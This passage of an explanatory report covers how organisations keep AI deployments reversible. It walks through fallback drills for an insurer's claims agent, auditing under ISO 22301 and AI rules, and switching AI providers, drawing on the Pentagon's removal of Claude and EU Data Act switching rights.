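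Even an unannounced drill usually makes the fault obvious, because staff can see that the AI is off. Bae and colleagues cite an exercise at a German hospital in which 20 intensive care nurses used monitors showing manipulated data. Only about 60 per cent recognised that something was wrong. An insurer could run a similar exercise on copies of claims, with the agent giving wrong answers, and measure how long handlers take to ask for it to be withdrawn.

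A fallback may also contain a second AI that nobody has listed. No AI Fridays, for example, allows automated code reviewers on its AI-free day. In a claims department, the second AI might be the software that transcribes telephone calls or sorts incoming post. The insurer can find it by blocking network access to every AI provider for the day and seeing what else stops working.

A second provider can fail at the same time as the first. OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI all had outages on the morning of 3 September 2026. Walker's *Widespread AI outage underway* (2026) called this unusual. SpaceXAI said a failure at its Memphis computing centre had affected partners that use it, but nobody had publicly confirmed a shared cause, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). An insurer that had passed a test of switching between two of these companies on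 an ordinary morning might still have had no working backup during the outages.

A drill has little value if nobody fixes the faults it reveals. If handlers who can't approve payments delay both the March and June drills, the insurer has only learned the same thing twice. Each fault needs an owner and a deadline, and the insurer should mark it as fixed only when a later drill confirms that it is.

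### When the drill itself causes harm

Customers whose claims wait because of a drill may fairly object that the insurer has made its service worse on purpose. A full day without AI delays about 600 claims by a day, or 600 claim-days of waiting. Compare that with a 20-day outage in which the fallback manages only 264 claims a day instead of 400. The shortfall of 136 a day builds up to

136 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 28,560 claim-days

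of extra waiting. Counting only delay, the drill is worthwhile if it has better than about a 2 per cent chance of preventing such a shortfall. An insurer that has never tested its fallback could easily believe that, but one whose last four drills went well might not.

The sum counts every day of waiting equally, and it offsets delays for some customers against benefits to others. A day's delay matters much more to a family without a roof than to someone with a broken windscreen. The insurer can leave urgent claims with the agent during early drills and include them only once handlers have shown that they can keep up.

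Parallel running avoids the harm almost entirely. As in Ulm, the normal service continues while a second team does the same work without the system. The insurer's agent would decide the live claims, and handlers would decide copies without seeing its answers. This doubles the work but tests the handlers' skill and speed well. It doesn't test whether payments go through or how customers react, and handlers may be less careful with decisions that don't count. The insurer can then give handlers real claims in stages, perhaps 5 per cent, then 20, then all the claims for a day, moving on only after each stage meets the error limit.

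In an emergency department or an air traffic control centre, the last stage may never be acceptable. The operator then has to rely on parallel running and on what it learns from real failures, so it must decide beforehand what staff will record when a failure happens.

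## Auditing reversibility under continuity standards and AI rules

The insurer's drill records may satisfy its own managers, but a regulator, a large customer or the board may want an independent check. Neither continuity standards nor AI rules supply all the criteria an auditor needs for that check.

### Two families of rules

Shelby divides the rules into two families. The first, which includes the EU's AI Act, concerns whether an AI system is trustworthy, meaning safe, fair, transparent and properly overseen. Harm, bias and opacity count as failures under these rules. The second, which includes the British operational resilience rules and the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), concerns whether a service survives the loss of something it depends on, and the failure is an intolerable interruption to that service.

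A claims agent can therefore pass every test of trustworthiness even though the insurer has nobody to replace it. TechRadar's *AI vendor dependency is becoming a resilience risk*, an opinion article from August 2026, describes organisations that lost access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models seemingly overnight in a dispute about export controls. A fairness assessment of those models would not have helped the organisations keep working. Conversely, an agent can treat some customers unfairly even though the insurer has 50 well-practised handlers who could replace it.

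Shelby attributes the gap partly to how firms divide the work. Data-science and model-risk teams handle trustworthiness, operations teams handle resilience, and the two rarely share a register. Shelby offers no survey of how common this is, but an auditor can check a particular firm in an afternoon by comparing the two registers. Any AI system that has a fairness assessment but no limit on how long the firm could manage without the system deserves a closer look.

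### What ISO 22301 requires

ISO 22301 is the international standard for business continuity management. The current edition was published in 2019 and amended in 2024. ISO lists a third edition as a committee draft, and comments on the draft closed on 10 May 2026, according to *ISO/CD 22301*, a page from Serbia's standards institute (ISS). An auditor should therefore still use the 2019 edition.

The requirements of ISO 22301 are generic, so an AI agent counts as another dependency of a service. An organisation chooses which services the standard will cover, but according to ISOQAR's *Guide to the requirements of BS EN ISO 22301:2019* (2025), every dependency of a chosen service is then in scope, even if the scope statement doesn't mention it. An insurer that includes claims can't leave out the AI agent it uses for claims or the company that supplies the agent's model.

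The main requirements are in clause 8, which begins with an impact analysis. According to *ISO 22301:2019 8.2.2*, a paraphrase by the compliance publisher The Art of Service, the organisation works out how the harm from an interruption grows over time, sets its recovery time objective and minimum service level, and identifies the people, resources and suppliers it would need to meet them. The insurer has already set both targets. Listing the agent as a dependency would add the model, its provider, the repair-price tool and the handlers who would take over.

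The organisation next chooses continuity strategies and the resources for them. BSI's *ISO 22301 Self assessment* includes a question on whether the organisation has evaluated its suppliers' continuity capabilities. For the claims agent, that means finding out how quickly the model provider could restore service and how much notice it gives before retiring a version. At least one strategy should work without any AI model.

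The continuity plans then set out who responds, whom they inform and how they recover. BSI's *ISO 22301 self assessment checklist* lists a procedure for standing down the response and returning to normal, but the insurer's requirement still lacks such a procedure.

Published guidance conflicts on exercises. BSI's *Strengthening Resilience with Business Continuity Management ISO 22301* (2024) says organisations don't need an approved exercise programme, only exercises based on a suitable range of scenarios. But clause 8.5 of the standard is titled "Exercise programme", and The Art of Service's *ISO 22301:2019 8.5* describes a programme that an organisation must maintain, with exercises at planned intervals and after significant changes, and a formal report on each exercise. An auditor should follow the standard. The insurer also has to decide which changes are significant, and should include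 new model versions.

Finally, the organisation evaluates whether these arrangements still work, at planned intervals and after any incident. ISOQAR advises reviewing a disruption even if nobody activated the response, to find out whether they should have. This is especially useful for AI. If the agent misread a policy clause for three weeks and stayed in service, the review should establish why nobody withdrew it.

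The standard's definitions leave two gaps. ISO (2019) defines business continuity as the capability to keep delivering "within acceptable time frames at predefined capacity". That covers speed and quantity but not accuracy, so the insurer needs its own limit on errors. The standard also defines a disruption as an unplanned deviation from expected delivery. An insurer that decides to take claims back because it no longer trusts the agent has planned the change, so it would be using its continuity arrangements outside their intended purpose.

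### Standards for technology and for AI management

The second edition of ISO/IEC 27031 appeared in May 2025. ISO (2025) describes it as guidance on restoring systems within agreed times, including systems that depend on outside services such as cloud providers. A rented AI model fits that description. But the guidance covers only the technology behind a service, so following it doesn't ensure that the insurer has enough handlers.

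ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI, and an outside body can certify that the organisation meets them. iTeh Standards' *SIST EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026) lists a European adoption of it. The standard covers the whole life of an AI system, from requirements to monitoring. However, the University of Edinburgh's lecture slides, *Implementation of 42001*, point out that its controls "leave many details undefined" and that most of the accompanying guidance uses "should".

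A NIST table that matches items in its AI Risk Management Framework to the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001 shows how little of the draft concerns fallback. The item on decommissioning AI systems safely corresponds only to a general control on operation and monitoring. The item on contingency plans for failures of high-risk third-party AI corresponds to controls on suppliers and on dividing responsibilities. The item on viable non-AI alternatives corresponds to requirements about resources. An insurer could satisfy all of these controls with a supplier file and a list of resources, without employing anyone who can decide a claim without AI.

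Since July 2025, ISO/IEC 42006 has added AI-specific requirements to the general rules for certification bodies. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) explains that auditors in this new market need specific competence, and Quinn (2025) reports that the standard is meant to prevent a "wild west" of unchecked firms. It should make audits more consistent, but auditors still assess organizations against the requirements in ISO/IEC 42001.

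### What AI rules require about stopping

Three articles of the EU's AI Act come closest to a reversibility requirement. Under Article 14, a provider must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can override or reverse its output and stop the system in a safe state, using a stop button or similar control. Article 15 mentions backup or fail-safe plans as an optional way to achieve robustness. Under Article 26, an organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk as defined in the Act.

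None of the three requires the organisation to keep its service running after it presses the stop button. Article 26 requires competence to oversee the AI, which may be quite different from the ability to do the job without it. A handler can be good at spotting odd refusals in the agent's drafts but very slow at assessing a flooded house from an empty form.

These duties also don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that *The National Law Review* reported as in force from 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Even then, they may not apply to the insurer, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not home and car claims.

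NIST's framework is more direct about ending the use of AI. It covers decommissioning and also calls for mechanisms and assigned responsibilities to disengage or deactivate systems whose results are inconsistent with their intended use. It sets no time limit or minimum service level, and organisations adopt it voluntarily.

The White House budget office issued two memoranda to US federal agencies in April 2025. M-25-21, on using AI, required agencies to have a plan for discontinuing high-impact AI that performs inadequately. M-25-22, on buying AI, required them to write contracts that protect them against lock-in.

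| Instrument | What it requires or recommends | Force in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| British operational resilience rules | Keeping each important service within its maximum tolerable disruption | Binding on the financial firms they cover |
| DORA | Resilience testing and control of technology suppliers | Binding on EU financial firms since January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14, 15 and 26 | A way to stop, robustness and competent overseers | Law, but not applicable until December 2027 or August 2028 |
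| ISO 22301 | Tested plans for continuing chosen services | Voluntary, unless a contract or regulator requires it |
| ISO/IEC 27031 | Restoring technology within agreed times | Voluntary guidance |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A system for managing AI | Voluntary, unless a contract requires it |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Deactivation, decommissioning and non-AI alternatives | Voluntary |
| M-25-21 and M-25-22 | Plans to discontinue inadequate AI, and purchasing terms against lock-in | Addressed to US federal agencies; suppliers are affected through contracts |

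The strongest obligations already in force therefore come from financial regulation, whose rules on exit plans for important suppliers also provide a precedent. Shelby concludes that a financial firm can't postpone its resilience work until the AI Act's high-risk duties begin.

### Carrying out the audit

The standard defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented comparison of evidence with set criteria. The criteria here are the terms of the insurer's own requirement. The auditor can be an employee if they are not responsible for the claims department or its drills.

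1. Sample the deployments. Suppose the insurer's register lists 40, of which six are critical. The auditor takes all six and a random ten of the other 34. If four of those 34 are more critical than the register shows, a sample of ten has a 77 per cent chance of including at least one. The auditor also looks through supplier invoices for AI that never reached the register.

2. Trace each deployment to a service. Starting from a customer's claim and following it to the payment is more reliable than starting from the register, because it reveals tools that nobody thought of as AI. For each one, the auditor notes who would do its work if it disappeared.

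3. Obtain the last drill record. It should give the date, the model version, the number of handlers, their output and error rate, and the faults they found. The auditor checks whether anyone fixed those faults. If there is no record, the fallback is an untested assumption, however good the plan looks.

4. Interview the named fallback staff. The auditor picks them at random and contacts them directly, without going through their manager. Useful questions are practical: when they last decided a claim without the agent, whether they can log in now, and how large a payment they may approve. The auditor then gives them a claim to decide.

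5. Watch a withdrawal. The auditor picks the date, and someone authorised to withdraw the agent gives the order, for a small share of claims if a full withdrawal would be too risky. The auditor times the handover and follows several claims until the money arrives. They also choose ten recent actions that the insurer has labelled restorable and watch staff reverse them on a copy of the records, since continuity standards are about keeping a service going and not about undoing what an agent did.

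6. Grade each finding against the requirement. GSDC's *ISO 22301 Lead Auditor*, a training body's checklist, has four grades: conformant, partially conformant, nonconformity and opportunity for improvement. An auditor who could not test something should record that separately, because lack of evidence doesn't show that the fallback works.

The interviews and the withdrawal take the most time, so an auditor under pressure will be tempted to drop them. But they are the only steps that can show whether people can do the work now.

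### A plan with half its people gone

Suppose the insurer's continuity plan is complete and the board approved it in January. The plan names 50 handlers. In the last drill, 11 months ago, they decided 410 claims in a day and made errors in 2 per cent of them. An auditor who read only these documents would find nothing wrong.

This auditor telephones five of the 50, chosen at random, and learns that three have left. If half of the 50 have gone, the chance of reaching five who are all still there is

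(25 × 24 × 23 × 22 × 21) / (50 × 49 × 48 × 47 × 46) ≈ 0.025,

so five calls would reveal a loss this large more than 97 per cent of the time. They would be much worse at revealing a small one. If only five people had left, the calls would miss it 58 per cent of the time. The auditor therefore goes on to compare the whole list with the payroll, and finds that 25 handlers have left.

The other 25 can each decide eight claims a day, or 200 in total, so fallback coverage is 0.5. They could still decide the 100 urgent claims, but 800 new claims a day would go undecided instead of the planned 600. After 20 working days, the backlog would be 16,000 instead of 12,000.

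The requirement should have caught this much earlier. It obliges the insurer to demonstrate its fallback again within 30 days of the number of available trained handlers falling below 50, which happened when the first one resigned in March. Nobody did so, because the personnel department closes a leaver's accounts but doesn't tell whoever maintains the continuity plan. The finding might read:

> The audit found a nonconformity because the insurer cannot decide 400 claims each working day without the claims agent, as required. Its plan names 50 handlers, but 25 have left and the others can decide only about 200 claims a day. The insurer also failed to repeat its demonstration after the number of handlers fell below 50 in March. The agent should be listed in Tier 1 of the register until handlers decide 400 claims a day within the error limit in a drill. Within ten working days, the Head of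 Claims must arrange temporary cover and report to the board on how long the shortage will last.

The Head of Claims may ask for "partially conformant" instead, since the plan exists and half of the people are still there. That grade makes sense when parts of a requirement can pass separately, and the auditor could fairly record the rule on urgent claims as met if the remaining handlers pass the other checks on skills and access. But 400 claims a day is a minimum, so a fallback that delivers only half of that has failed. A softer grade would allow the shortage to go unfixed until next year's audit.

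ISOQAR's guide distinguishes containing a problem from removing its cause. Hiring 25 handlers would contain this problem. To stop it from recurring, the insurer could automatically update the list of fallback staff after each resignation and alert the duty operations manager when the total falls below 50.

### What a certificate does not show

An insurer could hold an ISO 22301 certificate throughout all this. The certificate may not cover claims, because ISOQAR's guide allows an organisation to include only some of its products, or only their delivery to one country. A customer should therefore read the scope statement before relying on the certificate. A company that says it "conforms to ISO 22301" may have no certificate, since the standard also allows organisations to assess themselves and declare the result.

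The organisation also sets its own targets, because the standard is based on how much disruption the organisation is willing to accept. An insurer that chose a minimum of 50 claims a day and could meet it might pass, while one that aimed for 400 and reached 350 might have to explain a failure. Regulators can limit this problem by reviewing the targets, but a customer can't tell from a certificate alone whether the targets are adequate.

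Much of the audit evidence consists of documents. Saparning (2026) argues in *AI Deployment Authorisation* that ISO certification establishes whether an organisation followed the right procedures, but not whether a particular system should run in a particular place. In SureCloud's *ISO 42001 Annex A Controls*, the company's chief product officer reports regularly seeing organisations mark half of the ISO/IEC 42001 controls "not applicable" with no evidence. SureCloud sells compliance software, so it benefits from making this sound common. The officer also says that auditors check for such unsupported exclusions at the very start, which suggests that certification catches the crudest omissions.

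The audited organisation usually chooses and pays the certifier. BSI's guide to ISO 22301 offers training, a gap assessment, a pre-assessment and the certification audit, and supports its claims about the benefits with client testimonials. A comparison of how certified and uncertified firms recovered from real failures would be much better evidence. ISO/IEC 42006 has a section on conflicts of interest, but a certifier that fails too many clients can still lose business to a more lenient one. Large customers can avoid the problem by sending their own auditors, and a regulator could choose the auditor and bill the firm.

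### Certificates that can be revoked

A certifier can already suspend or withdraw an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. But that certificate covers how an organisation manages AI, so withdrawing it does not by itself stop any particular system. Saparning proposes a certificate for each deployment, which would work as a licence to operate and could be revoked if the deployment became unsafe.

In this scheme, a deployment consists of a model, its data, the actions it can take, the people involved, the means of controlling and stopping it, and its intended use. It receives scores from 0 to 100 for risk, alignment, externality (effects on third parties), control and auditability. It is usually approved only if its lowest score reaches the threshold set for that use and jurisdiction, so high accuracy can't make up for a missing off switch. Saparning defines risk as the probability and severity of harm,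 but this rule makes sense only if safer deployments get higher risk scores.

The certificate has an expiry date and may carry conditions, such as a human veto. The issuer can suspend or revoke it after a serious incident, if the evidence proves inaccurate, if the system changes beyond its approved scope, or if regulators raise the thresholds. Everyone who relies on the certificate can see its status in a public log. Saparning expects liability insurers to be the first to enforce the scheme, by refusing to cover uncertified systems.

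Tying permission to one deployment is better than certifying a whole organisation, and an expiry date means somebody has to renew the evidence. But the proposal has serious weaknesses. Saparning reports no trial and doesn't explain in any detail how an assessor would turn evidence into a score. The scheme stores a digital fingerprint of each document, which exposes later alterations but can't show that the document was true, so a list of 25 handlers who had already left would pass the check.

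The control score covers override and shutdown but not who does the work afterwards. Suppose a regulator finds a fault in a hospital's triage system, and the hospital can't triage patients without the system. Revoking the certificate could harm more patients than the fault does, so the regulator will probably hesitate, and the hospital will know that. The threat of revocation is credible only if the deployment is already reversible. An issuer could therefore require a recent drill and fallback coverage of at least 1 before granting a certificate. For less urgent faults, it could also set a notice period long enough for the fallback to start.

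An insurer can adopt the useful part of this scheme without waiting for a law. Its board could approve the claims agent for 12 months at a time and let the approval lapse unless an auditor has seen a successful withdrawal during that period. The board would schedule the audit early enough to leave time for repairs and a second attempt, so that a lapse doesn't abruptly stop claims processing.

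## What has to move when a customer changes AI provider, and what the law secures

An audit may find that the insurer's handlers are ready to take over but that its AI provider is the weak point. If the provider has doubled its prices or is about to retire the model, the insurer will want to keep its claims agent but buy the underlying model from another company. The insurer needs only a second model it has already tested to get through an outage, but to leave the provider permanently, it must also move or replace everything it has built around the first model.

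### What the insurer has to carry over

| What must move | What the insurer can export | What it must rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Claim files, documents and logs of what the agent received and produced | Little, if the format is documented |
| Prompts | The full text | The wording, since the new model may respond to it differently |
| Fine-tuned models | The training examples, and the model itself only if its weights are open | The training |
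| Search indexes | The original documents | The index |
| Agent memory | Usually the notes, as text | Links to open claims, and anything in the provider's own format |
| Tool connections | Connectors that follow a common standard | Credentials, permissions and the handling of errors |
| Test sets | Everything | Nothing, though the new model may need extra tests |
| Security approvals | The supporting documents | The approval |
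| Staff habits | Nothing | Knowledge of how the new model goes wrong |

A prompt is easy to copy, but some of it was written to correct the old model's faults. If that model kept overlooking the excess on an insurance policy, somebody will have added a sentence about excesses, and that sentence may lead the new model to mention them in every letter.

Fine-tuning means training a provider's model further on a customer's own examples. If the underlying model is proprietary, the customer normally rents the fine-tuned model and never receives its weights. The insurer can train a different model on the same examples if it kept them. However, the old agent may have written many of those examples, and some providers' terms restrict using their models' outputs to develop competing models, so the insurer should also check that it may use them.

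A search index lets the agent find relevant passages in old claims. A separate model turns each passage into a long list of numbers, and the agent looks for passages whose numbers resemble those of the question. Lists made by different models aren't comparable, so the insurer has to rebuild the index if it changes this model. That can be cheap. Suppose the insurer has five years of claims, 1.25 million in total, and each claim has ten passages of 500 tokens (a token is a short piece of text). At an assumed price of 2 pence per million tokens, processing all 6.25 billion tokens would cost £125. Rebuilding requires the original documents, so the insurer has a serious problem only if it kept the index without them.

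Agent memory consists of notes an agent keeps from one task to the next, such as a customer's preferred contact time or the state of a half-finished claim. If the insurer stores these notes in its own database, it can move them easily and leave out any written by a faulty version of the agent.

The test claims are probably the most valuable item on the list, because they can show within a day how a candidate model performs on the insurer's own work. Without them, the insurer has to rely on what the vendor says. It should store them somewhere that doesn't depend on its current provider.

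Staff habits are easy to overlook because a new model can be just as accurate as the old one and still let more errors through. Imagine that handlers review 1,000 draft decisions and each model gets 30 of them wrong, but only ten of those are the same. Handlers have learned where the old model slips, so they catch three quarters of the familiar errors and only a quarter of the unfamiliar ones. With the old model, 7.5 errors reach customers. With the new one, the figure is

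10 × 0.25 + 20 × 0.75 = 17.5.

These numbers are invented, but Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official who studies how people over-rely on machines, raises the same concern in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. Kahn expects the risk of over-reliance to be slightly higher early in a change of model. The insurer could reduce that risk by showing handlers the new model's mistakes on the test claims before the change.

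### What gateways and open-weight models solve

A gateway is software between a company's systems and all the models it uses. It translates each request into the chosen provider's format, so an engineer can redirect claims by changing a setting. It can also keep the company's own log of every request and answer, so the company doesn't have to ask the old provider for one.

Translating formats doesn't make models behave alike, however, so a prompt that works with one model may still fail with another. If the insurer uses a feature that only one provider offers, the gateway can't supply it through another. The insurer also comes to depend on the gateway itself, which handles every customer's file. If the gateway fails, the insurer loses access to both providers at once.

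An insurer that fine-tunes an open-weight model, which anyone can download, can keep a complete copy and move it to another hosting company or to its own computers, subject only to the model's licence. No provider can retire that copy. But the insurer has to pay for the computers and for engineers who can keep the system secure. When it eventually wants a better model, it will still have to rewrite the prompts, repeat the tests and seek a new approval, just as it would with a rented model.

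### How the Pentagon removed Claude

The best public example of a forced change of provider comes from the US Department of Defense. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using technology from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and gave the Pentagon and similar agencies six months to phase it out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk the same day.

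According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic argues that current models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, that mass surveillance of Americans violates their rights, and that the government acted illegally in penalising the company for insisting on exceptions for both uses. The Pentagon argues that the military must be free to use its software for every lawful purpose, and that a supplier's restrictions could make a model shut down in the middle of an operation.

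The courts have divided over the two legal designations too. In August a federal judge in California set one aside. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, Reuters reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Federal Times, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In November Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it probably would.

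Until then, Claude was the only AI model permitted to run on the Pentagon's classified systems. Under Secretary Emil Michael said that realising this was a "whoa moment" for the department's leaders (Fortune, 2026). Almost everything on the insurer's list other than the model itself caused trouble. A source close to Palantir, the contractor that hosted Claude on the secure networks, told Scientific American that replacing the model would be simple.

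Approvals looked like the slowest part of switching. In Reuters interviews carried by Air Force Times, one contractor expected recertification to take months, and the head of a security company put it at 12 to 18 months when a new system replaces an existing one. One source said Palantir would also have to rebuild parts of Maven, its platform for intelligence analysis and targeting, which used prompts and workflows that its developers had built with Claude's coding tool. Other developers stood to lose agents they had built to sift large amounts of data.

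Staff also resisted. Many thought the alternatives were worse, and one contractor said that xAI's Grok often gave different answers to the same query. Some delayed because they were still building workflows on Claude. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly, betting on a settlement before the deadline. An insurer can expect the same resistance from any team that thinks management may change its mind, and could reduce it by moving one team at a time and cancelling the old credentials as each team finishes.

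Some organisations did not know what they had to remove. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) reports that a contractor may not realise that one of its applications relies on Claude, because software companies buy from and partner with one another. The Air Force's research laboratory gave its contractors until 1 August just to report their use.

The Pentagon's chief information officer could grant exemptions, but only for critical work with "no viable alternative" and a plan to manage the risk, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. This is a sensible rule for an insurer to copy, because each application identifies a component the organisation can't replace.

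In March, the Pentagon's chief AI officer said it would take more than a month just to start moving the tools used in operations in Iran (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). By 1 May, the department had agreed to use models and services from eight other companies on classified systems. In September, Michael said that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved and that Maven had moved "months ago" (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

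In October, Pentagon officials confirmed to the BBC that the military had stopped using Claude. The Taiwanese outlet Newtalk summarises the BBC's report in *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026). Several sources told the BBC that the military had kept using Claude until early October, including in operations against Iran. A former defence official said that such tools are not plug and play, and that removing them after integration is painful.

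Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026) counts the Pentagon's move off Claude as more than a month late. That is correct if the deadline was 27 August, six months after Hegseth's announcement. But a memo of 6 March allowed 180 days, which moved the deadline to 2 September, and a nearly identical memo of 2 April restarted the 180 days, which moved it to 29 September. The department was at most about two weeks late by that last date. A reversibility requirement with a time limit should therefore say who may change the limit, and it shouldn't be the people who have to meet it.

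Seven months is faster than the gloomier forecasts, but it is hard to interpret because nobody has published what the change cost or how well the new models do the work. The Congressional Research Service still lists the difficulty and cost of switching as a question for Congress to consider. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster, but Michael also led the negotiations with Anthropic. An anonymous official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home did the work of four hours on government systems. The official blamed missing features, such as the ability to build agents, so this comparison is also weak evidence about the models.

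The Pentagon had two advantages that an insurer may lack. Large rivals were eager to replace Anthropic, and the department could keep using the old model while it prepared the replacements, even though it had declared Anthropic a risk. On the other hand, an insurer doesn't need clearance for classified networks. Kahn described Claude's use in March as closer to a chatbot than an agent acting alone. A claims agent that makes payments would have more connections to rebuild.

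This was a test of changing provider. The Pentagon never attempted the much harder test of returning to human work. One official told Reuters that staff had gone back to searching some large datasets by hand in Excel, but nobody has reported how much slower or less accurate that was.

Breaking Defense noted that a court could require agencies and contractors to undo much of their removal of Claude, and Reuters found contractors wondering whether to remove it in a way that would let them return quickly. An insurer that leaves a provider could likewise save the old prompts, settings and test results in case it returns, since they cost almost nothing to keep.

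Michael concluded that the Pentagon should never have relied on one model, whoever made it. The appeals court's reasoning suggests that using several models would only partly solve the problem. Anthropic said it had no remote "kill switch" in the software. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the judges answered that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the department can't use systems that "remain trapped in amber". A customer with several providers can choose among their new versions, but it still depends on a provider to make them.

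### The EU's right to switch

The Pentagon could dictate terms that an ordinary customer has to negotiate. In the EU, the Data Act gives customers some bargaining power through its chapter on switching providers, which has applied since 12 September 2025. The chapter covers "data processing services", mainly cloud computing, and protects customers in the EU, so an insurer in Dublin could rely on it but one in London could not.

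The contract may require at most two months' notice of a switch. A transition of no more than 30 calendar days follows, during which the old provider has to help, keep the service running and keep the data secure. If the insurer gives notice on 1 March, the switch should be complete by the end of May. A provider that can show the 30-day limit is technically unfeasible may take up to seven months for the transition instead. The customer may extend the transition once, for as long as it thinks appropriate. After the transition, the customer has at least 30 more days to retrieve its data, and the provider must then erase what is left.

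Since January 2024, providers have been allowed to charge no more for switching than their own costs, and from 12 January 2027 they may charge nothing. These limits mostly affect fees for moving data out, which are small for a claims agent. If each of the 1.25 million claims takes up 4 megabytes, the insurer has 5,000 gigabytes to move, and the ban saves it £350 at an assumed 7 pence per gigabyte. The rest of the move costs £100,000 if rewriting prompts, reconnecting tools and testing take 200 working days at £500 each. The ban matters much more to a business that stores huge quantities of video.

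The ban doesn't cover early termination penalties, so a customer two years into a five-year contract may still face a large bill. Providers can also still charge a customer that uses two of them side by side for the cost of moving data between them. This affects, for example, an insurer that holds a second provider in reserve.

The customer is entitled to its "exportable data", meaning the inputs, outputs and metadata generated by its use of the service. The definition excludes trade secrets and intellectual property belonging to the provider or a third party. The customer may also take its digital assets, such as applications, if it has a right to use them that doesn't depend on the contract it is leaving.

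The chapter requires only providers of basic infrastructure, such as rented processors and storage, to help customers achieve functional equivalence. Functional equivalence means that, for features both services share, the new one delivers a materially comparable outcome from the same input. Infrastructure providers only have to take reasonable steps within their power, and no provider has to make a rival's service perform as well as its own. Providers of platforms and finished software instead have to offer open interfaces free of charge and, where no common standard exists, export the data in a commonly used, machine-readable format.

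### Whether the Act reaches models and fine-tuned weights

The Data Act defines a data processing service as on-demand network access to a shared, scalable pool of computing resources. A model that thousands of customers use over the internet seems to fit, since each request uses the provider's processors. A provider could argue that it sells answers and that the processors are incidental, but that argument would also exclude most online software services, which the Act is plainly meant to cover. The customer has the stronger argument, but a provider could still dispute it because the definition doesn't mention AI models.

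If the Act applies, the insurer can take its claim files and the logs of what the agent received and produced. It can probably also take the prompts and training examples it supplied, and the notes the agent made while working for it. A provider might try to withhold details of how its memory system organises those notes, as a trade secret.

Fine-tuned weights are the hard case because they combine the insurer's contribution with the provider's. The insurer's examples shaped them, so they look a little like data that the customer helped to generate. But they also contain the provider's own model, which the provider will describe as a trade secret, and under the Act, providers need not hand over protected assets. Some methods of fine-tuning store the changes in a small separate file, but that file would be useless to the insurer without the model it modifies. The insurer probably has no right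 to the weights of a proprietary model that it fine-tuned, but an open-weight model that it uploaded and adapted itself is probably an asset it can take.

The law does little to secure the rest of the inventory. The insurer already owns its test claims if it kept them. Open interfaces make tool connections easier to rebuild. No provision requires the insurer's security team to approve a new supplier or helps its claims handlers learn where the new model makes mistakes.

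Customers may have even less protection when a supplier builds an AI service specially for them. If a service's main features are mostly custom-built and the supplier doesn't sell it widely, the Act already exempts it from the functional equivalence requirement and the ban on switching charges. A custom-built claims agent could be exempt, although custom-built systems are often the hardest to leave.

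### What the Digital Omnibus has changed so far

The Digital Omnibus has postponed duties under the AI Act but has not yet changed any of these switching rules, because the part that amends the Data Act is still under negotiation. Member states agreed their position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and any part of the text could change before the two sides agree (Cornelißen, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026).

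The Commission proposed lighter rules for custom-made services other than infrastructure, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explains, and exemptions from some switching rules for small providers. In the Commission's version, both apply to contracts concluded on or before 12 September 2025. The package would also supply standard clauses for cloud contracts, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. These could help an insurer without specialist lawyers.

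A cut-off date makes the exemptions much less worrying, because they would then spare suppliers from rewriting old contracts without weakening new ones. Without it, a provider could adapt a claims agent to each insurer and permanently escape most of the switching chapter. In a draft opinion, the European Parliament's legal affairs committee (2026) accepted that small companies and providers of tailored services need some relief, but warned that wide exemptions could weaken portability and split the switching rules into several regimes.

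The negotiations may also leave existing doubts unresolved. Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* notes that the Council's compromise text did not provide the changes, or at least clarification, that businesses wanted on several points. An insurer signing a contract now would do better to specify in it that prompts, memory and logs count as exportable data than to wait for the law to be clarified.

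### Chatbot memory and the rights of individuals

Individuals have an older right under Article 20 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. They can obtain the personal data they provided to a company, in a commonly used, machine-readable format, and can have it sent directly to another company where technically feasible. The right applies only to automated processing based on the person's consent or a contract with them. A claimant might use it to move documents from one insurer to another, but the insurer can't use it against its AI provider because only individuals have this right.

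Under guidance from the EU's data protection authorities, the data a person has "provided" includes what a company observes while they use a service, but not what the company infers from it. Someone who has talked to a chatbot for a year can therefore take the conversations with them, but Article 20 may not cover a note the chatbot saved after inferring that they worry about money. Such notes are a large part of what makes a chatbot seem familiar. The person can still ask to see the note under the separate right of access, but that right doesn't guarantee a format that another chatbot could use.

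Some providers have made this easier without a legal order. Anthropic and Google offer tools for importing memory, in which the user asks the old chatbot to write out what it remembers and pastes the answer into the new one. This needs no cooperation from the old provider, but the answer may leave things out or include made-up details. A full export of past conversations is more complete, but it is long and unsorted, so the new assistant has to work out again what matters.

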